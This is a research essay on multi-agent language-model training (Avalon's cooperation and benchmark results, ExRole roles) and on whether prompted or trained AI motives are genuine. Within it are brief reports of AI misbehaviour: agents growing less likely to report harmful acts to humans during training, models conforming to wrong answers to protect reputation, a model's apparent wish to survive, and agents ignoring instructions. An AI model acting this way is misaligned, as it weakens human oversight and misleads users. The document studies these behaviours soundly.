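Under a collective reward, a colleague's success counts as much as an agent's own. In attempts with at least two specialists, the share in which a specialist's reasoning included a plan or offer to help a colleague rose from about 10% early in training to close to 60% by the end. These figures don't measure how often specialists actually helped, and the rise may again partly reflect longer attempts, which leave more room for an offer. But the offers also became more specific. In a late betting task, a specialist noticed that a model was missing from the shared files and offered to help the colleague who was building it.

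If training had taught the agents to care about the total for any group they belong to, they should also have cooperated more in social dilemmas. General Reasoning tested this at ten points during training, starting at step 50, with payoffs it wrote into the prompts.

In one game, agents gave an average of 49% of their tokens to a common fund at step 50, 81% at step 100, 31% at step 150 and 51% at step 200. When agents could punish one another, they gave 94 to 97% at every stage, so the threat of punishment had a much larger effect than training.

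The stag hunt had eight players, and at least six had to choose the stag for the hunt to succeed. Players who chose the hare were guaranteed four tokens. The share choosing the stag fell from 98% to 56%, and the average number of successful hunts in three rounds fell from 2.97 to 1.47. If each agent had independently had a 56% chance of choosing the stag, about 24% of hunts would have succeeded. In fact 49% did, which suggests that some groups kept cooperating while others gave up together.

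In the stag-hunt tests, the agents mentioned the safety of the guaranteed payoff in their written reasoning in 84% of cases at step 50 and at least 96% from step 150 onwards. Their reasoning did not become more openly selfish. A single agent can't make the hunt succeed, so it may choose the hare because it doubts the others' reliability rather than because it is indifferent to them.

Other tests point in different directions:

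- In a simulated fishery, agents asked for close to the sustainable catch throughout training, and the fish never ran out.
- In a contest between two teams, agents at first spent 56% of their tokens on harming the other team. This fell to about 2% around step 150 and was 10 to 12% near the end. The agents kept most of the tokens they saved, and never gave more than 1% to a fund that benefited both teams.
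- In another scenario, two of eight crew members had to leave a vessel, and probably die, so that the air would last for the others. Enough agents left in time in all 270 runs up to step 190. At step 200, two of 30 crews drew lots, most of those drawn declined to go, and the air ran out.

These results seem to fit a tendency to help colleagues on a shared task and to cooperate where others have a clear incentive to do the same. They don't fit a general motive to benefit one's group. The Avalon-M1 agents, like Piche and colleagues' agents trained on a combined score, had no practice with situations where their own payoff and the group's diverge.

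The large swings are another reason not to read too much into any one stage. They come from a single training run, and generosity might peak at a different stage in a second run. There are also no test results from before step 50, so the tests may have missed effects of the first quarter of training.

General Reasoning also tested the agents in three scenarios that involved harmful acts. Throughout training, the agents almost always refused to take part. In two of the scenarios, however, they became less likely to report to humans and did not recover, and the experiments did not isolate the cause.

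### What the organisation adds to performance

An eight-specialist organisation scored higher than a single agent with the same weights on 12 of 16 benchmarks, and its average score across all 16 was 3.6 points higher. But the organisation's nine agents can write far more text than one, so General Reasoning added two comparisons. In the first, a single agent had to keep working until it had written as many tokens as the organisation. In the second, eight agents worked independently, and another copy of the model then chose one of their answers.

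| Task | Single agent | Organisation | Single agent, same number of tokens | Eight independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proofs | 23.8% | 39.0% | 38.8% | 34.8% |
| Professional work (JobBench) | 21.4% | 37.0% | 33.0% | 25.2% |
| Research reports | 50.5% | 57.4% | 56.0% | 50.4% |
| Facts that are hard to find | 19.3% | 28.0% | 20.7% | 35.8% |
| Work in a computer terminal | 48.3% | 41.6% | 42.7% | 49.4% |
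| Hard software repairs | 27.5% | 23.5% | 29.4% | 25.5% |

General Reasoning ran the comparison on 11 benchmarks where the organisation beat the ordinary single agent. The extra tokens alone produced about four fifths of the gain, and nearly all of it in mathematics. The independent agents did almost as well as the organisation on average. They did much better than the organisation at finding obscure facts, where one of eight attempts often succeeds and the copy that picks the answer can recognise the correct one. The organisation's advantage was largest in professional work, where agents have to divide a task or combine several results.

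Organisation did not help with programming in a terminal or with hard software repairs. The score on the repairs fell from 27.5% to 23.5%, but this result is uncertain because the difference is only two tasks out of 51. With only two specialists, the score rose to 35.3%. More specialists can get in one another's way, especially when they edit the same files. The organisation also did worse in a betting simulation, where it lost 22.8% of its money on average, compared with 4.4% for the single agent.

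The clearest benefit was speed. A single agent with the same number of tokens took about three times as long as the organisation, and the independent agents took nearly twice as long. In mathematics, for example, the organisation took 48 minutes on an average problem, compared with 132 for the single agent. These times come from the logs and assume fixed processing speeds, which removes differences caused by a busy server. The organisation was faster because its agents wrote at the same time. The deadline rewarded this speed by making more work per hour valuable, but it gave no bonus for using fewer tokens.

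The harness does not produce these gains by itself. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, which started from the same pre-trained model as Avalon but had different later training, scored 2.7 points lower on average as an organisation than as a single agent. So some of Avalon's ability to benefit from colleagues is learned. Avalon may have learned to use this particular message board and set of tools rather than to work in teams generally. General Reasoning also had no comparison version of Avalon trained on the same tasks only as a single agent, so it is unclear whether collective training produced a better model than ordinary training would have.

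### Do roles from experience work better?

The benchmark results don't show whether Avalon's roles contributed to its scores, because General Reasoning did not test organisations with random roles or no roles. *ExRole* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison with teams of three agents that search for documents and answer questions. All three agents ran the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B.

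The method derives roles from records of earlier teamwork. For each turn, a program computes 30 numbers that describe what the agent and its team have done so far, such as how often the agent has searched or answered. A small neural network turns these numbers into a summary that helps predict the agent's next action, whether the agent will find useful evidence, and the team's final reward. The program then groups similar summaries into clusters. For example, a cluster with many early searches becomes a "Researcher", and one with many late, well-supported answers becomes a "Verifier".

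Liu and colleagues put these roles into the agents' prompts and trained the model with a reward for the team's result, plus credit for useful individual turns. The controls used handwritten roles, random roles, no roles, or the derived roles assigned to the wrong agents. The table shows the share of answers that exactly matched the correct one on three sets of 200 questions.

| Source of the roles | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA |
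|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier teamwork | 31.5% | 49.0% | 30.0% |
| Written by hand | 13.0% | 31.5% | 33.0% |
| Random | 16.5% | 36.0% | 34.5% |
| Shuffled | 8.5% | 42.3% | 33.5% |
| No roles | 20.0% | 38.0% | 33.5% |

A more closely matched test suggests that something other than the derived roles produced most of the large improvement on the first two sets. Liu and colleagues trained four versions of the team on MuSiQue with the same settings: one with derived roles, one with credit for individual turns, one with both, and one with neither. The version with both scored 30.0% and the version with neither scored 29.0%, a difference of two questions out of 200. Adding the roles raised the score by 3.5 points when agents received credit for individual turns and by 0.5 when they did not. Each version was trained only once, so even the larger difference could be chance.

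The team with neither component also scored nine points higher than the "no roles" team in the main comparison. The large gaps in the table may therefore reflect other differences in how Liu and colleagues trained or set up the controls. On HotpotQA, where agents had to search all of Wikipedia, the team with derived roles did worse than every control team but better than a single agent, which scored 27.0%.

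The roles did change how the agents behaved. When Liu and colleagues varied the agents' roles and the order of their turns, Researchers searched in 96.6% of their turns, Analysts in 85.8% and Verifiers in 61.3%. Agents given a different role took on the habits of that role. As in Yang and colleagues' mathematics teams, assigning roles in the prompt can reliably divide the work without improving the answers.

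The roles, too, came only partly from experience. Liu and colleagues wrote the list of four possible roles and the templates for their instructions, so the earlier teamwork only determined which templates the program chose and how it filled them in. Avalon's CEO can invent any title and description, which makes its roles harder to test because each organisation has different ones.

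## Whether a prompted motive counts as genuine

Isabella wanted to hold a Valentine's Day party in Smallville because researchers had written that wish into her memory. The wish led her to invite guests and decorate the cafe, much as a person's wish would. Whether she really wanted the party depends on what "really" means, and her wish fits some meanings better than others.

### Four meanings of "genuine"

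A motive may be genuine in the sense that it explains and predicts what the agent does. Isabella's wish fits this sense well, since anyone who knew about it could have predicted that she would invite people.

"Genuine" may also mean that the motive lasts without the prompt. Isabella's wish to hold a party would not have lasted. If Park and colleagues had deleted it, along with every memory that mentioned the party, her next prompt would have given her no reason to hold one.

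Some people count a motive as genuine if it is the agent's own and nobody assigned it. Maria's decision to bring Klaus comes closer to this than Isabella's plan to throw a party, though the researchers had written Maria's crush on Klaus into her biography.

Finally, a genuine motive may be one where the outcome matters to the agent, as it does to a human host who is disappointed when guests stay away. When guests stay away from Isabella's party, her memory stream gains a few lines, but those lines don't show that their absence matters to her.

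Experiments can address the first two meanings. Researchers can change a motive and see whether behaviour changes too, or delete its text and see whether the behaviour continues. They can also trace where a motive came from, but no experiment can settle how much outside influence is too much for the motive to be the agent's own. It is harder still to test whether anything matters to the agent, because a system to which nothing matters could behave the same way.

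### A character with motives, played by a model without any

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, argue that a chatbot plays a character who has motives. Novels, screenplays and biographies in the training text provide the characters, including rejected lovers and machines that turn on people to protect themselves. In their view, the model itself has no goals, not even hidden ones, because "it is role-play all the way down".

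Unlike an actor, who usually knows the part in advance, a language model starts without a settled part. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of 20 questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks it yes-or-no questions and then gives up. The chatbot names an object that fits all its answers. If the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well, so it had never settled on one. In the same way, the model maintains a range of characters that fit the text so far, and the range narrows as the conversation goes on.

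A character's motive can still have a definite cause inside the model. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, trained a small language model on 10,000 short articles from an invented encyclopedia. Some of its authors believed one set of statements, some another, and some both. The articles didn't name their authors, but Andreas could identify the type of author with 98% accuracy from the trained model's internal state early in an article. When Andreas started the model in the average state for the first type, it wrote like that type 89% of the time. The model as a whole held neither set of beliefs, but it could enter a state that made it write as if it held one of them.

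Andreas describes a desire in similar terms, as a part of an agent's state that is very informative about its actions but independent of what it has observed. By that standard, whether "you are selfish" in a system prompt gives an agent a desire depends on whether we count the prompt as part of the agent or as something it observes.

One objection to the role-play view is that a theft does the same damage whoever or whatever commits it. Shanahan and colleagues accept this, writing that once an agent can send email or use a bank account, the distinction between acting for itself and playing a character who does so begins to look "a little moot". The distinction still matters for predicting behaviour, because a motive that belongs to a role should change when the text suggests a different role. This seemed to happen when GPT-4o attacked its neighbour far less often after reading that it was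 a player in a game.

A more serious objection is that the argument mainly concerns models that have only been through pre-training. Shanahan and colleagues say it is unclear how later training affects their view, and that the distinction between the model and its characters may start to break down. The characters that Maiya and colleagues trained into small models tended to persist when the models were told to drop any role-play, as one would expect if training had made one character the default.

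Shanahan and colleagues reply that it is still a mistake to take literally a fine-tuned model's apparent wish to survive. They also ask what the model would want to preserve, since a chatbot might try to protect its hardware, the program running all its conversations, or only the present conversation. This is a good reason for caution about attributing a wish to survive, but it matters less for a motive such as helpfulness, which an agent can pursue without any view of what the agent itself is.

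### Whatever best explains the behaviour

Interpretationism, a view associated with the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, does not require a performer behind the character. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) summarise it roughly as the claim that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if its behaviour is well explained by supposing that it has them and is rational. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) add that its desires are the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs are whatever would have to be true for those actions to promote those goals. On this view, if an agent in TerraLingua keeps walking north and eating what it finds, it wants energy and believes there is food in the north.

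The definition doesn't depend on where a desire is stored, so a line in a prompt can give an agent a desire, just as training can. Isabella wanted the party for as long as the wish guided her actions. She would have stopped wanting it if someone had deleted the wish from her prompt, but people also stop wanting things, so this doesn't show that her desire wasn't genuine.

DeVita objects in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* that this view attributes mental states to too many artificial systems. A thermostat acts as if it wants the room to be at 20 degrees. An interpretationist can reply that a desire has to explain something that a simpler account does not. The rule "switch on below 20" predicts everything the thermostat does. No comparably short rule predicts that Isabella will ask a friend to help decorate, or postpone the party when she reads about an epidemic.

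On this view, a model can also lack a desire. Goldstein and Levinstein allow that a model's behaviour might be too disorganised to support one. In the dictator game, Gemini 2.0 Flash gave away much more when the currency was called "BTC" than when it was called "Bitcoin", and no sensible attitude to money explains that difference.

Lederman and Mahowald make a more cautious case that language models have desires. They challenge the idea that models are like photocopiers, which pass on the meaning of human text without adding any. They argue that models can use new names to refer to new things, and the meaning of those names can't simply be copied. If interpretationism is true, they say, this ability is direct evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions, so anyone who thinks the theory might be true should become somewhat more confident that models have them.

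Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that methods for matching a model's internal features to beliefs and desires are too fragile on their own, and that researchers should ground them in behaviour. The encyclopedia experiment provided that grounding. Setting an internal state changed what the model wrote, which gave Andreas good reason to link that state to a type of author.

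An interpretationist and a defender of the role-play view could disagree about who had the motives in Smallville, and no measurement of the agents' behaviour could decide between them. One model ran all 25 agents, so the model itself can hardly have wanted both Isabella's party and Sam's election as mayor. An interpretationist can attribute each desire to an agent, meaning the model together with that agent's prompt and memories. Shanahan and colleagues would say that each desire belongs to a character and that nothing literally has it.

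### Goals that an agent forms for itself

Other philosophers think a real agent needs goals that nobody gave it. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, 2024) starts from the idea that some things are up to an agent. It is up to a cat whether it pushes a glass off the table, but not whether it sheds hair. A Mars rover can drive without help, but it isn't up to the rover whether to explore Mars.

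In their model, an agent's history, the range of things it can do, and its surroundings all influence its actions and goals. Its actions then change all three. Every autonomous system starts with goals from a designer, which for animals is, metaphorically, nature. Agents are distinctive because they form new goals while pursuing the original ones. A capuchin monkey looking for food learns from other monkeys to crack things open with a stone, and may then try to crack open any object it comes across. A system whose first goal was assigned can therefore still count as an agent, but only if it goes on to form new ones.

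Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think the Smallville agents fit this model inside their simulation. Some changed their plans to attend a party after an invitation, and the new plans became memories that could affect later ones. By contrast, they regard Coscientist, a GPT-4 system that designs and carries out chemistry experiments, as more of a tool. It can act in a real laboratory, but its memory resets after each experiment, so it has no history from which to develop goals. They conclude that language-model systems are not yet full agents, and suggest combining Coscientist's tools with Smallville's memory.

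This view may reverse the usual ranking of prompted and learned motives. All copies of a model share the same weights, so a tendency stored there belongs to every copy. An individual agent's experiences are recorded in its memory file. A goal that the agent formed from those experiences and stored as text would then be more its own than anything in the weights.

The difficulty is that a language model can easily produce new goals. Project Sid's harness prompted the model to write a social goal for each villager every 5 to 10 seconds. A guest who accepts an invitation may only be showing the agreeableness the model learned in training. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil can reply that a new goal has to grow out of the individual's history and influence what the individual does later. Researchers could test this by giving two agents the same starting memories, letting them live through different weeks,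 and then offering them the same choice. If the agents choose differently, and swapping their memories swaps their choices, the difference comes from their histories.

Even then, Isabella would be a hard case. Her interests changed over two days because she kept accepting other agents' suggestions. Her new interests came from her own history, but van Lier and Muñoz-Gil also want an agent's actions to be free of manipulative or distorting outside influences. It is unclear whether this was distortion or ordinary social life, since people's interests also drift towards those of their friends.

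### Needs and as-if stakes

Some outcomes matter to a living thing because it dies if they go wrong. Anagnou and Salge, citing work by Benthall and Salge, point out that language models don't metabolise, don't lead a precarious existence and have nothing to lose if they stop running. They therefore call anything that seems to be at stake for a model an "as-if" stake, meaning that the model acts as though something matters.

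They divide these stakes by source. *Context-level stakes* exist only while the relevant text is in the model's input, like the 100 points for a match in the naming game. *Emulated stakes* come from training and persist across contexts. This distinction closely follows the one between prompted and learned motives. Some prompts mix the two. For example, a model asked "what do you recommend choosing?" is prompted to make a value judgement but has to draw the values from its training.

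Anagnou and Salge's main example of an emulated stake is conformity. In an experiment by Zhu and colleagues (2025), the prompt listed wrong answers from several other participants to a question that the model could answer correctly on its own. The model often switched to the wrong answer, although nobody had asked it to agree and the other participants were only lines of text. The model may have taken the others to be better informed. To test for a social motive instead, Bito and colleagues (2026) used questions that had no correct answer. Five of six models showed signs of a social motive, such as conforming more when the ballot carried their name or counted towards a performance review.

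The models acted as if they had a reputation to protect, presumably because they had learned from text by people who did. People may conform partly because conforming helped their ancestors learn from others and avoid punishment. According to Anagnou and Salge, a model inherits this tendency without the conditions that made it useful, so it may conform even when doing so makes no difference.

Letting agents die in a simulation does not by itself make their existence precarious. Agents in TerraLingua die when their energy runs out, but that energy is a number in the harness. When it reaches zero, the harness stops prompting the model for that character, while the same model, with unchanged weights, continues to run the neighbouring characters. Anagnou and Salge accordingly treat the survival behaviour in Sugarscape as another emulated stake.

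It is less clear why a goal should require a need at all. A retired judge may spend years on chess problems without needing them to stay alive. Anagnou and Salge argue that what is at stake for animals ultimately comes from biological drives, and the judge's hobby may come from them too. That would explain where human goals come from, but it wouldn't show that every goal must have the same origin. The theory is more convincing if "genuine" means that something matters to the agent. If nothing can go well or badly for a system, it is hard to see how anything could matter to it.

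Explaining what a group does doesn't require that its agents really have something at stake. Anagnou and Salge's own tests for a norm only require agents to act as if they did.

### Is a trained motive more genuine than a prompted one?

A learned motive usually lasts longer than a prompted one, but it isn't obviously more the agent's own. Anagnou and Salge compare fine-tuning on human preferences with training a dog to sit. The treat works because the dog already likes food. A developer who fine-tunes a model also designs the reward, so even what is at stake for the model comes from outside it. After training, the reward is gone, but the model still acts as though pleasing the user mattered.

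People also get many of their goals from others, and experimental economists depend on this. Vernon Smith set out the reasoning, which he called *induced value theory*, in *Experimental economics* (1976) and restated it in *Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory* (1980). Suppose an experimenter studying a market for a made-up good promises to pay a buyer $5 for their first unit, $4 for the second and $3 for the third. If the market price is $3.50, the buyer should buy two units and earn $1.50 + $0.50 = $2, because a third would lose 50 cents.

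In general, let R(q) be the total payment for q units, p the price and U the value that the buyer places on money. The buyer chooses q to maximise:

U[R(q) − pq]

At the best quantity, U′ · (R′(q) − p) = 0. U′ is positive as long as the buyer prefers more money to less, so R′(q) = p. The buyer therefore keeps buying until the payment for one more unit equals the price, however much the buyer cares about money. This lets the experimenter create demand for something worthless without knowing what the buyer feels.

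Smith points out that ordinary economies also assign value to things that would otherwise have none. Nobody would want shares in the car maker Chrysler if they carried no claim to its earnings and assets. Assigning a value to something doesn't make the resulting motive fake, and a buyer who bargains hard for a made-up good really is trying to get it.

The comparison with language models is imperfect because the buyer takes the money home. The buyer's assigned goal depends on a desire for money that existed before the experiment, whereas an agent in the naming game gets only text about points. The agent is closer to another of Smith's cases, in which people act as if their profits were real. Smith writes that such experiments can be informative, but that their results are more likely to depend on the experimenter, the participants and the difficulty of the task. The same caution applies to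 agents whose behaviour can change with a few words in the prompt.

Smith also notes that imaginary profits cause no problem if players value them for the sake of the game and prefer more to less. The same could be true of points for an agent. Smith's basic condition is that a person given a costless choice between two options that differ only in the amount of the reward always takes the larger. Researchers could check this before any game with language models. De Melo and colleagues used a harmony game that served as a rough version of this check, and three older models often failed it.

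Real people don't care only about money, so Smith's experiments also had to limit other motives. In some, traders earned a five-cent commission per trade to make up for the effort of trading. Experimenters also commonly told participants only their own payoffs, to reduce the influence of envy and generosity. In the naming game, by contrast, agents knew that both players got the same payoff, and some accepted a loss to lower the other's score. Removing the other player's payoff from the prompt would be an easy way to test whether rivalry affects the result.

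### Whether models choose what they say motivates them

If a model can report its own motives, researchers might learn them by asking it. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) had five models rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do each of about 1,300 tasks, from explaining computer code to counting to a billion. The models included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are old by late 2026.

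Each model rated every task twice in separate sessions, and the two ratings had an average correlation of 0.88, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Shanahan and colleagues suggest sampling a model repeatedly to recognise answers it is making up on the spot, because such answers vary widely. The ratings were mostly stable, although Llama 3.1 8B's two ratings of a task differed by about 16 points on average.

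Nahum and colleagues then offered the models pairs of tasks and told them to choose one and do it. The larger the gap between the ratings, the more likely the model was to choose the task it had rated higher. When a model made the same choice twice, the chosen task had scored about 12 points higher on average. The researchers stopped each model once it had chosen, so it never had to do the work. The result shows that the models' ratings tended to match their stated choices, but not that a model would give up anything for the task it preferred.

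The link to performance was weaker. Ratings had a correlation of 0.33 to 0.41 with the quality of the work, as judged by another language model, and accounted for roughly 11 to 17% of the variation in quality. Some of this correlation probably reflects ability. A model that rates counting to a billion as unappealing will also do it badly, because no model can finish it in one reply. To separate motivation from ability, researchers would have to compare tasks of equal difficulty.

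The researchers also added a sentence before some tasks to raise or lower motivation. A promise of $1,000 or a threat of punishment made models more likely to choose a task, and a sentence that called the task futile made them strongly avoid it. Discouraging sentences reliably reduced effort and quality. Encouraging sentences raised the models' motivation ratings every time, but their effect on the work differed from model to model, so a model can report more motivation without doing better work.

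The discouraging sentence included the words "there is no point in trying hard", which are close to an instruction not to try. The effect of money is more interesting, because a language model can't spend it. In four of the five models, the threat of losing money had a stronger effect than the promise of gaining it, as it often does in people. This fits Anagnou and Salge's idea of an emulated stake.

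Nahum and colleagues also asked 162 people how motivated a typical person or a typical AI system would be to do 60 of the tasks. The models' ratings matched the expectations about people slightly better than those about AI. The models reported high motivation to volunteer at an animal shelter, which a text-only program can't do. This suggests that at least some of the reports describe what a person would say. Nahum and colleagues conclude that models behave as if they have motivation, but make no claim about an inner state.

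### Drives built into the harness

Some researchers try to give agents drives that last longer than a single instruction. An early example is D2A (Desire-driven Autonomous Agent), which acts to satisfy a set of desires instead of carrying out a fixed task. *Beyond Self-Interest* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a concern for others. Its system, ASVO, gives each agent eight desires, such as comfort, with levels from 0 to 10. After every action, the harness prompts the model to estimate how each level would change and what the other agents' levels are.

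The harness then computes how satisfied the agent is:

S = average of (current level − expected level) + δ

The constant δ keeps the result positive. From the agent's own satisfaction and its estimate of the others', the harness calculates an angle:

θ = arctan(S_other / S_self)

This angle is meant to represent the agent's *social value orientation*, a psychological measure of how much someone weighs other people's interests against their own. Each agent is assigned a type (altruistic, prosocial, individualistic or competitive) that has a permitted range of angles. The model proposes several actions, and the agent takes the one that should best satisfy its desires while keeping the angle within the range for its type.

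Suppose δ is 5 (an invented value). Alice's desires are on average 1 point below what she expects, so her satisfaction is 4, and Charlie's are 1 point above, so his is 6. The angle is arctan(6/4), or about 56 degrees. If a power cut then lowers Alice's average to 3 points below what she expects, her satisfaction drops to 2 and the angle rises to about 72 degrees. By this measure she has become more altruistic, although she has done nothing for Charlie. The formula measures who is better off, not how much Alice cares about him.

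Lin and colleagues ran the system in simulated schools, workplaces and families. In the school, ASVO's behaviour scored 4.80 out of 5 for naturalness, compared with 3.55 for D2A, but the four language models that judged the behaviour also generated it. Altruistic and prosocial agents cooperated more than the other types, but the prompts named each agent's type, so the word "prosocial" itself may have caused much of the cooperation. The agents' angles also stayed within their ranges, but the harness selects actions to keep the angle there and rewords the prompt whenever it strays, so this isn't evidence of a stable character.

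Mikeda and Goertzel (2026), in *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI*, object that D2A's desires are still "text-prompted". They want a program to keep a lasting record of an agent's needs, such as competence, certainty and good relations with the user. The strength of each urge would be:

uᵢ = ωᵢ · φᵢ(tᵢ − nᵢ)

Here tᵢ is the target for need i, nᵢ is its present state, ωᵢ is its importance, and φᵢ is a curve that makes a large gap much more urgent than a small one. If a user writes something confusing, the gap for certainty grows, and the program may choose to ask a question. The language model writes the question only after the program has chosen to ask one. This is meant to keep each need within a healthy range, as a body regulates its temperature, so that the agent doesn't pursue any need without limit.

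The objection applies only partly to ASVO, because its harness stores the levels as numbers and makes some of the choices. But the model estimates every level from text and proposes every action. In Mikeda and Goertzel's design, more of the motive would be in the program rather than in the prompt or the weights, so it could persist even if the prompt or the model were changed.

The drive would still be assigned, and it would be hard to say that anything mattered to the agent. If the number for good relations fell to zero, the program would choose different actions, but nothing would happen to the system that it needed to avoid. An engineer could make the power supply depend on the number, and the agent's existence would then be literally precarious. Its behaviour might not change at all, however, so whether it would also have a need depends on the theory.

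### Tests that would count as evidence

Behavioural tests can show how far a motive resembles a person's in its effects. Suppose an agent in a simulated town looks after a public garden. Researchers could test its motive in these ways:

| Test | Change to the simulation | Result that would support a motive | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Delete the garden from its instructions and memories | It finds the garden and tends it again | Other text still hints at the job |
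| Resistance | Tell it to leave the garden alone | It objects or continues | It ignores or misunderstands instructions |
| Cost | Charge it more and more for water | It pays up to a consistent limit | It can't work out the cost |
| Carry-over | Replace the garden with a reef that needs care | It protects the reef | The new wording suggests the same role |
| Sanctions | Let neighbours fine it for wasting water | It wastes less | It obeys the word "fine" |

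A purely prompted motive fails the persistence test by definition. It can still be genuine in some sense, just as an employee may work hard for a firm's goals and drop them after leaving. A prompted motive can also pass the other tests while the prompt is present, so passing them doesn't show that a motive came from training.

When an agent acts against its prompt, the reason is easy to misread. Claude's agents in Emergence World voted for nearly every proposal despite an instruction not to. They may have had a strong learned tendency to agree, or they may have failed to apply a general instruction to each vote. A clearer test would give a specific instruction and check that the agent can repeat it correctly before it acts.

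What an agent will give up or risk for a goal is better evidence of its motives than the opinions it states, especially when researchers vary the amount. If an agent waters the garden when it costs 1 credit but not when it costs 20, that gives some idea of how much it values the garden relative to its other aims. The models that Nahum and colleagues tested never had to give anything up for their choices. Agents in Sugarscape did have to risk poison to reach the treasure, but only at one level of danger, so the experiment couldn't show how they would have responded to a smaller one.

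A test of whether a motive carries over to a new situation should keep the outcome the same and change the words and actions. Tennant and colleagues rewarded a model for the players' combined points, and it carried over the action of cooperating but not the goal behind it.

The sanctions test needs care because language models are good at apologising. Anagnou and Salge warn that an agent may express regret and promise to change, then carry on as before. If harsher fines produce only longer apologies, the fines aren't affecting anything the agent acts on. Researchers should therefore measure agents' water use rather than their messages. They should also vary the size of the fine while keeping its wording the same, since an agent that responds equally to fines of 1 and 50 credits is probably reacting to being told off.
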